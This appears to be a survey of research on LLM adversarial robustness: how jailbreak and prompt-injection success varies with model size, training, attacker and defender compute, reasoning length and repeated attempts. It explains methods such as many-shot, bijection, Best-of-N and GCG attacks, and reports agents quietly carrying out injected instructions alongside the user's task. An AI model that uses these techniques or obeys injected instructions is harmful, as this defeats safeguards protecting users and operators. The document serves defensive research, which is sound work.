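The rates for separate attacks are more informative than the overall correlation. Hypothetical framing presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, while obfuscation disguises its wording, for example with a cipher. The bottom row gives the rank correlation with model size, calculated from the published rates.

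| Model | Size | Hypothetical framing | Obfuscation | All five attacks | All five, fully harmful replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82% | 60% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7B | 94% | 72% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 66% | 62% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3 | 8B | 18% | 64% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 26% | 60% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 56% | 56% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
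| Phi-4 | 14B | 32% | 62% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Correlation with size | | −0.64 | −0.19 | −0.64 | +0.32 |

The seven models rank in the same order overall as they do under hypothetical framing. They differ little under obfuscation. An evaluator who had tested only the three Llama models would have found that size helped a lot against hypothetical framing but not against obfuscation.

The sign of the correlation also depends on what counts as a success. If only fully harmful replies count, the correlation is +0.32, so the larger models look slightly worse. That figure deserves little trust, since an ASR of 1.2% is three replies out of 250. The −0.64 also deserves little trust, because Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated the judge against human labels, and a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm in a preliminary check. The judge was also Phi-4, the largest of the seven models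 tested, so it was grading its own replies.

### What else changes along with size

Comparing models from one family removes some differences unrelated to size. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 480 synthetic prompts containing prompt injections. The attack success rate was 32.1% at 0.5B, 37.5% at 1.5B, 37.1% at 3B, 47.0% at 7B and 42.5% at 14B.

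The 4.5-point drop from 7B to 14B is weak evidence that vulnerability peaks at 7B. To fit the 14B model on one graphics card, the team quantized it, storing each weight in only four bits. Quantization can change how a model behaves, so the drop may not be due to size alone. Chance would also produce a drop at least this large about one time in six, even if all 480 prompts were independent. They weren't, because the team made them by combining 40 injected instructions with a few templates.

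The rise from 0.5B to 7B is harder to explain by chance, but some of it may reflect the larger model's greater ability to do the tasks. With no attack present, the smallest model got only 75% of the ordinary tasks right, while the 7B model got all of them.

The same scan included Llama-3.1-8B, which also got every ordinary task right but had an ASR of 27.1%. That is 20 points below the Qwen2.5 model of nearly the same size, a bigger gap than any within the Qwen2.5 family. Yu, Xing and colleagues mention two possible causes that they didn't test, the training recipe and the chat format (the markers that separate the user's words from other text).

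In the white-box jailbreak that Xiu and colleagues ran on the same family, Qwen2.5, the largest model tested withstood 28 times as many rounds as the smallest. Larger Qwen2.5 models were thus more resistant to a jailbreak but, up to 7B at least, less resistant to prompt injection. Both results can be true because the two kinds of attack test different skills.

For agents, the direction varies between families. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, had 19 models carry out 40 tasks such as repairing and deploying software, by typing commands into an isolated computer. They hid 56 kinds of attack in the files, settings and program output that the agents would come across, and collected 26,220 attacked runs without added defenses. These are the results for the open families in which they tested more than one size of the same generation, or close to it:

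| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B and 8B) | 29.9% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | 18.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B and 32B) | 20.9% | 25.7% |

A 4B Qwen model scored 10.4%, and including it would make the Qwen trend look much steeper. But it belongs to the newer Qwen3 generation, so including it would mix the effect of size with whatever else the developers changed between generations.

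Among OpenAI's models, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who saw only the finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

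Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.2%, the lowest in the benchmark, is misleading. A cost limit cut the model's runs short, and the team warns against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. That rate came from a language-model judge, which gave Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 a higher rate of 8.4%. But on a second measure, which looks for concrete traces such as altered credentials, Sonnet's rate was 11.4% and Haiku's was 8.6%.

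Even the program that connects the model to the computer affects the result. The team replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, with the same model and task, and only 102 of 456 (22%) succeeded again. Some drop is expected when only past successes are rerun, but one this large suggests that a size comparison made in one such program may not hold in another.

Whether larger models are harder to attack can depend on the type of attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked the 1B, 3B and 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model. Reward models score the replies of other models during training. In one attack, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good reply and counted a success if its score went up. This worked more often the larger the model was. In other attacks, they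 made many small edits to a bad reply until it outscored a good one, and the 3B model was generally the hardest to fool.

### Attacks that use the model's own abilities

A larger model can usually follow more complicated instructions, learn more from examples in its prompt and keep track of more text. An attack that relies on one of these abilities may fail on a small model and succeed on a large one.

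Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) introduced an attack of this kind, called POATE, in *Turning Logic Against Itself*. It replaces the harmful request with a question about the opposite, harmless goal and gets the model to produce the harmful content as a contrast. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of five families, using three sets of 50 requests. On average, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points higher for the larger models on the three sets, respectively. A reply counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and a human reader judged it so.

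Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger models' better reasoning and instruction-following. That is plausible because the model has to work out what the contrast would be, but they didn't measure those abilities separately. A ten-point difference on a set of 50 requests is only five requests per model, and one of the five pairs was GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which differ in much more than size.

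The same abilities can help the defender. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to work out the intent behind a prompt before replying, POATE's attack success rate fell from 74%, 58% and 86% on the three sets to zero on each. But the attack stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how the defense would do against an attacker who knew about it.

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2025) describes an attack that uses a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The attacker teaches the model an invented code by example, then makes a harmful request in that code. Weak models can't learn the code and reply with nonsense, but strong models can understand the request and answer it, even though their safety training dealt mostly with ordinary language.

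Huang and colleagues could make the code simpler or more complicated. More capable models were more severely jailbroken, and the codes that worked best on them tended to be more complicated. Testing every model with one fixed code is therefore risky. If the code is too hard for the small models, they will look safe, even though a simpler one might have broken them.

### How a longer memory creates a new attack

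*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The attack fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. A few such conversations had little effect on a well-trained model, but with up to 256 of them, the attack worked on several leading models of the time.

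The effect followed a power law. If n is the number of examples, then

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply, which is lower when the model is more likely to give that reply. C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how quickly additional examples change that, and K is the level the curve approaches. Within one model family, Anil and colleagues found that larger models tended to learn faster from the examples and so needed fewer of them. Ordinary safety training mainly raised the starting point and left α about the same, so the attack needed more examples but still worked.

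In a hypothetical example, K is zero and the attack succeeds once NLL falls to 2. With C = 20, the attack needs 100 examples against a small model with α = 0.5 and about 27 against a large one with α = 0.7. If safety training doubles C to 40 for both, the attack needs 400 examples against the small model and about 72 against the large one. Training makes both models harder to attack, but the trained large model can still be broken with fewer examples than the untrained small one.

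Now suppose that each example takes 100 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A window of 4,000 tokens, typical in early 2023, has room for 40 examples. The attack needs 72 to work on the trained large model, so an evaluator who tried the longest possible prompt would correctly report that it failed. If the developer then extends the window to 100,000 tokens, the attack fits easily, even though the number of parameters is the same and the safety training may be too. The evaluator couldn't have found this weakness in the old model because 72 examples didn't fit in its window.

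The same can happen with other new abilities. An attacker can't hide an instruction in a picture until the model can read images, and can't get a chatbot to forward a user's messages by email until it can send email. Tests run before a model gains an ability cover only the attacks that were possible then.

### One task, two attacks

Search engines can use a language model to rank documents by relevance, and anyone whose document is being ranked can plant an instruction in it. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such instructions. Objective hijacking tells the model to choose the attacker's document, and criteria hijacking redefines what counts as relevant. The model had to pick the best of two or four documents, and the attack succeeded if the model switched to a document it had passed over before. Each setting had 4,096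 cases, minus some invalid answers.

| Model | Objective hijacking, two documents | Criteria hijacking, two documents | Criteria hijacking, four documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
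| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 90.5% |

With four documents, criteria hijacking gets stronger with model size in both Gemma 3 and Qwen3, then levels off among the largest models. Yin and colleagues describe this as the general pattern for that attack. Objective hijacking gets stronger with size in Gemma 3 but not in Qwen3, where it works at least 90% of the time even on the smallest model, so its success rate has little room to rise. With two documents, the results for criteria hijacking are much less regular, falling by 72 points from the first Qwen3 model to the second and by about 21 points from Gemma 3 12B to 27B.

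The attack's success also depends on where the attacker puts the text. The figures in the table are for an instruction at the end of the document. Moving the criteria instruction to the start lowered its two-document ASR against the 32B Qwen3 model from 95.4% to 57.9%, but barely changed it against the 0.6B model (75.3% to 74.6%). So the largest model is more vulnerable than the smallest when the instruction comes last, but less vulnerable when it comes first.

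Part of the rise in Gemma 3 probably comes from the larger models being better at ranking documents. Yin and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked documents without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1B model scored 0.23, while an ordinary keyword search scored 0.51, so the model was hardly doing the task the attacker wanted to hijack. The 4B model scored 0.67.

That explanation doesn't work for Flan-T5, a pair of older models with 0.8B and 3B parameters. They ranked documents well, at 0.66 and 0.69, yet the attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time on average. Flan-T5 has an encoder-decoder architecture, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Most current language models process text only from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this difference explains the resistance, and they may be right.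 But both attacks were fixed texts from an earlier paper about other models, and nobody had adapted them to Flan-T5. The result is a good reason to test this architecture against stronger attacks before relying on it.

### Does training matter more than size?

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from *HarmBench* that training data and methods matter far more than size. Their best evidence comes from adversarially training a 7B model on prompts from a gradient search called GCG, which they updated as the model learned to resist them. GCG then succeeded against this model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. Its success rate was thus only 1.6 points lower on the larger Llama 2 model than on the smaller one, but about 25 points lower on the adversarially trained model than on either.

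The adversarially trained model also did better than an otherwise similar model without this training under every attack tested, but the improvement was smaller against methods unlike GCG, including two in which another language model writes the prompts. Averaged over a wider set of attacks, both Llama 2 models were more robust than the adversarially trained one. The benefit of adversarial training, like that of size, therefore depends on the attack.

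The differences between families are weaker evidence for the claim. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B differ in pretraining data, chat format and many design details as well as safety training. When one has twice the ASR of the other, something besides parameter count must be responsible, but the comparison can't show what. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, Mistral gave at least partly harmful replies to 46% of undisguised requests, while no other model did so for more than 4%. Weak refusal training is therefore a likely cause in that case.

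Even models in the same family rarely differ only in size. A developer may train the small model on the large one's outputs, give it less data or release it months later. If the small model is easier to attack, any of these differences could be the reason. They could also cancel out a real effect of size, so that small and large models appear equally easy to attack.

Across the jailbreaks and 7B to 70B models in *HarmBench*, model family appears to have mattered more than size, and the adversarial training experiment suggests that differences in training may explain this. The conclusion is much less certain for attacks that depend on a model's ability. In many-shot jailbreaking, ordinary safety training increased the number of examples the attack needed but didn't change how quickly the model learned from them, and larger models learned faster. Size is also an imperfect measure of ability,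 since a new 4B model may be more capable than an older one several times as large. When another language model writes the attacks, the target's ability relative to the attacker's may matter more than either model's size.

Separating the two influences would require testing models of many sizes, trained with the same recipe, against several kinds of attack, each at a range of compute budgets. Howe and colleagues came closer to this than most. They varied the compute of both attacker and defender in experiments on the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families.

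## Who gains when both sides spend more compute?

The attacker gained in experiments by Howe and colleagues. At every model size they tested, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage, though, and the team thinks defenders could gain the advantage if models keep growing. Developers can also spend compute after training by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which helps a lot against some attacks and hardly at all against others.

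### Testing size without a judge

Howe and colleagues worked mainly with classifiers rather than chatbots. They took ordinary language models, replaced the part that picks the next word with one that picks one of two labels, and trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so these tests need no judge. Very small models can also do most of the tasks well, so the comparison could run from 7.6M to 11.6B parameters in Pythia, a family of open research models, and from 0.5B to 14B in Qwen2.5.

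Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so its models differ in little besides size. This avoids most of the doubts that arise when comparing sizes within a commercial family. Qwen2.5 is a stronger and newer family, but its developers have not released its training data.

In the Spam task, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In Helpful, it picks the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and in Harmless, the more harmless. In PasswordMatch, it checks whether two strings are identical, and in WordLength, it compares the lengths of two words. In StrongREJECT, the only generation task, Qwen2.5 chat models receive harmful requests and GPT-4o judges whether they answered.

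All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of the prompt. The simplest, RandomToken, tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. BEAST needs only black-box access. It builds its string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

The strongest attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which needs white-box access. It is a text counterpart of PGD, an attack on images that changes colour values by tiny amounts. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so GCG uses the gradient only to estimate which single-token swaps would push the model toward the wrong answer. It tests a sample of those swaps on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. Howe and colleagues ran this search separately for every example, which is a stronger attack than reusing one string on all of them.

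### Size on its own

When the number of GCG steps was fixed, larger Pythia models were often harder to fool, but not on every task. On IMDB, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On Spam, it was higher for a 6.7B model than for a 124M one. On WordLength, size made no visible difference.

The Qwen2.5 results were no clearer. Larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not obviously on Helpful. StrongREJECT was the only task where each larger model was more robust than the one before. The models tested on it were chat models that had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each training example.

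### Attack compute pays off steadily

The results for attack compute were much more regular. As the attacker spent more, the ASR rose smoothly for all three attacks and at every size. Howe and colleagues describe the rise with a straight line on a log-odds scale, like the one in the worked example earlier:

log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

Here p is the ASR, C is the attacker's compute, b sets the starting level and a measures how much extra compute helps. While p is small, the formula is close to the power law p = 10ᵇ · Cᵃ. If a is 1, for example, ten times the compute raises an ASR of 0.1% to about 1%, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 9%. In the formula, extra compute always raises the ASR. The curve bends only as it nears 100%, where each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining failures by about a factor of ten.

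A GCG step takes more compute on a larger model because the attacker has to run that model. To compare sizes fairly, the team measured attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. For Pythia, this is equivalent to counting attack steps. By this measure, extra GCG compute generally raised attack success less against larger Pythia models on four of the six tasks, while size made almost no difference on PasswordMatch and WordLength. With BEAST on Spam, extra compute raised attack success more against the larger models.

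### Training against the attack

The defender's compute went into adversarial training. Howe and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, aimed at the model as it currently is.
2. Add the attacked examples to a pool that grows with every round.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the original training data. At most 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and for those that fooled the model most.
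4. Train the model on these examples and save a copy for testing.

The attack also gets stronger, from 8 GCG steps at the start to 64 at the end. If it stayed at 8 steps, it would soon stop working on the improved model, and the model would learn little from later rounds.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. The benefit carried over to a 128-step GCG attack, twice as long as any used in training, and accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach a given robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round used more.

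On Spam, a GCG attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pretraining compute, an attack of the same strength succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the attack success rate still rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute.

### The offense–defense slope

How much more does an attacker have to spend when the defender trains for longer? Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed to reach a 2% ASR against the compute spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart has the form

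A = c · Dᵐ

where D is the defender's compute, A is the compute the attacker needs, c is a constant for that model, and m is the slope. If m is 1, doubling D doubles A, so the ASR stays at 2% when both sides double their spending. The measured slope was below 1 at every size.

Suppose the slope is 0.5, an invented value. If the defender spends 100 times as much compute on training, the attacker needs to spend only 10 times as much to keep the ASR at 2%. An attacker who also spends 100 times as much is using ten times the compute needed to hold the ASR at 2%, so the ASR rises above that level.

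The slope shows only which side's position improves as both budgets grow by the same factor. A slope below 1 doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending, because A is the compute used to attack a single input, while D is used once, for training that protects every input. An attacker with a 2% ASR also needs to attack about 50 inputs for each success.

Howe and colleagues still think defense could win because the curves for larger models lie higher on the chart and further to the left. This means an attacker needs more compute to attack a larger model that has had a given amount of defensive training. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

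This forecast depends on defenders continuing to move to larger models, because an attacker whose compute grows as fast as the defender's still gains on any model that stays the same size. It also extrapolates from small models and simple classification tasks. Howe and colleagues point out that the slope might improve for the defender with a method that finds training examples using less compute than GCG. But they found that the slope was even worse for the defender when the attacker used an attack that the training had not covered.

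### Moving the attack to the start of the prompt

All the adversarial training used strings at the end of the prompt. Howe and colleagues tested how far the protection extended beyond that.

Models of every size that were trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that puts its string in the same place, and their resistance kept improving with further training. Training against the weak RandomToken attack gave much less protection from GCG. It lowered GCG's attack success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped large models even less.

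The most revealing test still used GCG and changed only where the attack string went in the prompt. With the string 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of the robustness they had gained on Spam, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. With the string at the start, no model size reliably resisted the attack.

An attacker can defeat this defense with the same method by putting the string in a different position. The models may have learned to discount text at the end of a prompt rather than to ignore irrelevant text in general, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

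The test with the attack at the start of the prompt took a lot of compute, so the team ran it with only one random seed, which leaves the exact curves uncertain. Results for the intermediate position varied by task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with it on Spam but not on Harmless, which is much harder. Larger models seem to generalize better to attacks close to those in their training. That is evidence for the defender's side, but it doesn't help against an attacker who is free to use less similar attacks.

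### Different attacks on one compute axis

Real attackers can also choose a method that uses less compute. Counting steps hides the difference in compute between methods, because one GCG step may run the target model more than a hundred times, while trying a ready-made jailbreak runs it once. Two studies from 2026 therefore measure the compute each attack uses in FLOPs.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of jailbreak: optimization, prompts that a model refines itself, selection among many samples, and genetic search, which combines and mutates prompts. For each, they fitted a saturating exponential to the success score as compute grew. A curve of this kind can be written as

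S(C) = S_max · (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

Attack success rises quickly with compute at first and then levels off at S_max, with C₀ setting how soon this happens. Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to achieve more with the same compute than attacks that use optimization, and they produced less conspicuous text. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful output.

Under the formula that Howe and colleagues used, enough compute always brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. A saturating exponential can level off well below that, but its ceiling, S_max, applies to only one attack method.

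Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran three attacks for up to ten steps each on chat models, using 200 harmful requests from *HarmBench*. Besides GCG, they used an attack in which a 7B model rewrites the prompt after each failure, and one that picks at random from eight published jailbreak templates. These are the results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models they tested, with compute in trillions of operations:

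| Attack | Compute to reach 50% ASR, 0.5B | Compute to reach 50% ASR, 7B | ASR after ten steps, 0.5B | ASR after ten steps, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

With GCG, the larger model took 20 times as much compute to break as the smaller one, but with templates it took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects strongly against compute-intensive gradient attacks and very little against low-compute ones.

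The factor of 20 overstates the protection that size gives. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes roughly 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to fool. The compute for a template attack rises more slowly, partly because it includes an 8B judge, which uses about the same amount whatever the size of the target. The ASR after ten steps avoids this problem and supports a milder version of the same conclusion. Size helped noticeably against GCG but barely against the other two attacks, neither of which needs the model's weights.

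Defensive training had equally uneven effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial prompts written in natural language. The extra training lowered the ASR of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% and that of the templates from 86% to 83%, but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%. The team attributes this to GCG's odd strings lying outside what the training covered. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but it doesn't obviously explain why the ASR nearly doubled.

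Some kinds of training compute don't strengthen the defense. Tulu 3 is an open model family whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage, which trained the model on example answers. That rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. A safety test on an early version would have understated the final model's vulnerability to this attack.

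The attacker can also save compute by searching on a smaller model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on the 0.5B model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, 15% of the requests succeeded. The success rate levelled off early, so more compute used this way would have helped little. All these tests stopped at ten steps, and none adapted the attack to a particular defense, so they don't show how much higher success rates could go.

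### Letting the model think for longer

The basic weakness of adversarial training is that the developer has to guess the attacks in advance. Reasoning models offer a different way to spend compute. They write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and the developer can let them reason for longer when the stakes are high.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from their own company, OpenAI. They did not adversarially train the models for the tests or tell them about the attacks. They varied both how long the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker put in.

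Many of the tests used arithmetic. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, and the attacker could write anything inside it. The goal was to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Zaremba and colleagues tried many-shot attacks, attacks written by another model over up to 25 attempts, and a white-box attack that directly sets the model's internal representation of the passage. More attacker effort usually raised the attack success rate, and longer reasoning usually lowered it. For many-shot attacks with a fixed amount of attacker effort, the rate fell toward zero as reasoning got longer.

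With very little reasoning, some attacks failed because the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate rose with slightly more reasoning, then fell as reasoning increased further. Someone who compared only the shortest settings would have concluded that more reasoning makes a model less safe.

Longer reasoning also helped when the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read, and in most settings the attack success rate fell to zero. Human attackers had more success. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing which of five levels of reasoning they were facing. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. This is a real improvement, but a person can still make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

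### Where longer reasoning didn't help

Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions, the most important of which concerns harmful requests. Against 35 known jailbreaks, the model became almost steadily more robust as it reasoned longer. But when another model devised attacks using requests from the same benchmark, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the test rather than the models. The attacking model often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information on the topic. OpenAI's rules may allow a model to answer such requests, but the judge still counted the answers as successful attacks. This explanation is plausible, and it limits what the good results show. Reasoning can help a model apply an explicit rule with no exceptions, like the one in the arithmetic tests, but it can't supply a rule where the policy is vague.

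Attackers can also target the reasoning itself, using a "think less" attack that gets the model to cut its reasoning short. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A developer can at least detect it by watching for unusually short reasoning. Increasing the average length of reasoning helps, but when a model reasoned for much longer than usual at a given setting, attacks succeeded more often than at the median length, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

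Longer reasoning also helped little against some adversarial images. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that on one set of these images, the attack success rate against a version of o1 fell only from 46% to 39%, even with the longest reasoning shown. They suspected that reasoning can't undo an attack that has already corrupted what the model perceives. If so, longer reasoning should help more once adversarial training has made the model's perception more robust.

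To test this, researchers compared three related models that read images, one without adversarial training, one with light training and one with heavy training. They ran a strong PGD attack on each model and added an instruction to trust the prompt over the image, repeating its key sentence up to five times as a crude way to use more compute. The number of steps needed to break the model rose only from 6.2 to 7.4 without adversarial training, compared with 6.7 to 9.2 with light training and 25.4 to 63.2 with heavy training.

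The test behind these averages used a repeated sentence instead of reasoning and covered only 12 combinations of image and target. A second test used step-by-step reasoning on 200 adversarial images. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points with no training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the three gains are too close together to show that training made the difference. The PGD result is better evidence that the two kinds of defensive compute reinforce each other.

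### When the attacker can see the reasoning

The OpenAI tests counted an attack as successful only if it changed the final answer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens if the attacker can also see the reasoning, as anyone can with an open model. It tested 12 open models, with reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

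When only the final answer counted, the results largely confirmed the earlier findings. QwQ, a 32B model, ignored about 75% of injected instructions with the longest reasoning, up from about 35% with the shortest. It also became better at keeping a secret in its instructions. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whatever the limit on its reasoning.

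When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content, the trend reversed. For one 14B model, the share of prompt-injection cases with clean reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. They explain this with a simple argument. If each token carries at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the probability that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

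1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry this risk, but extending a text can never reduce the number of leaks in it.

How much the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the model leaves a password out of its answer but writes it in visible reasoning, the attacker still gets it. Visible reasoning can also contain harmful details that the answer leaves out. The reversal matters much less for prompt injection, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does. If the model mentions an injected instruction in its reasoning but then ignores it, the attack has failed.

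Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models can call other software while they reason, so an injected instruction can do damage before there is any final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with open models, and one model went from resisting 100% of attacks to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Because the software was simulated, the result suggests a risk but doesn't measure deployed systems. Hidden reasoning can also be exposed. In a public competition, people extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini, at least ten times for each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

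### Does the thinking change the decision?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) suggests why longer reasoning does so little against harmful requests. For four open reasoning models with about 7B to 20B parameters, the study trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

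Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always ended in the same decision. Forcing a model to think beyond its natural stopping point didn't help. Turning reasoning on changed the usual response to at most 30% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

ASR alone can make a defense look more successful than it is, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. One of the defenses that Ri and colleagues tested trains a model on safety reasoning that the model generated itself. It lowered the ASR of Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9%, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

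*RAPO* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. In its tests, responses that refused a jailbreak contained a larger share of safety reasoning than responses that complied. As attacks became more complex, that share shrank and the ASR rose. The paper proposes training models to reason more about safety when a request is riskier. In Ri and colleagues' comparison, this method cut the ASR of Olmo, a 7B model, from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised wrongful refusals from 21.2% to 49.9%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both rates rose.

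These results are compatible with the gains against prompt injection, where the model has an explicit instruction and can check the suspicious text against it. With a harmful request, the model has to judge what the user wants, and these models seem to make most of that judgment before their visible reasoning starts. All four models are small by current standards, so larger ones may use their reasoning better.

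Longer reasoning may also not help against an attacker who has tampered with a model's training data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack that made a model insert advertisements succeeded about 80% of the time however long the model reasoned. Another attack, which planted a mistaken idea, became 12% less successful as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the mistake came back at 4,096 tokens and above.

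Attackers have also started to design attacks specifically for reasoning models. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes one that succeeded up to 50% of the time against agents built on large open models, while ordinary prompt injections with the same goals never succeeded.

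## What happens when the attacker tries a thousand times instead of once?

An attack that almost never works on the first try can succeed on most requests after enough tries. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. They found that 0.6% of harmful requests succeeded when made once in plain words, and 78% succeeded when they tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each. How fast the success rate climbs varies by model and by attack, and can't be inferred from a single-attempt score.

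Researchers write ASR@N for the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a request, sends the altered request, and has a judge check the reply. It repeats this with new random changes until a reply is harmful or it has used up its N attempts. It needs only black-box access and doesn't use failed attempts to choose later changes.

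Hughes and colleagues tested the attack on eight text models and defended systems, using 159 requests from *HarmBench*. With 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on about half of the requests or more against every one. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% for a single plain request to 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for a single plain request was also near zero, but after 10,000 attempts the two models were 28 points apart. Many successes came early. A run of up to 100 attempts per request broke GPT-4o on half of the requests and cost $9.

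The random changes matter as well as the repetition. With 500 attempts on three text models, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the same request resent unchanged. But successful prompts often failed when resent, working again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack seems to succeed mostly by luck, over thousands of attempts.

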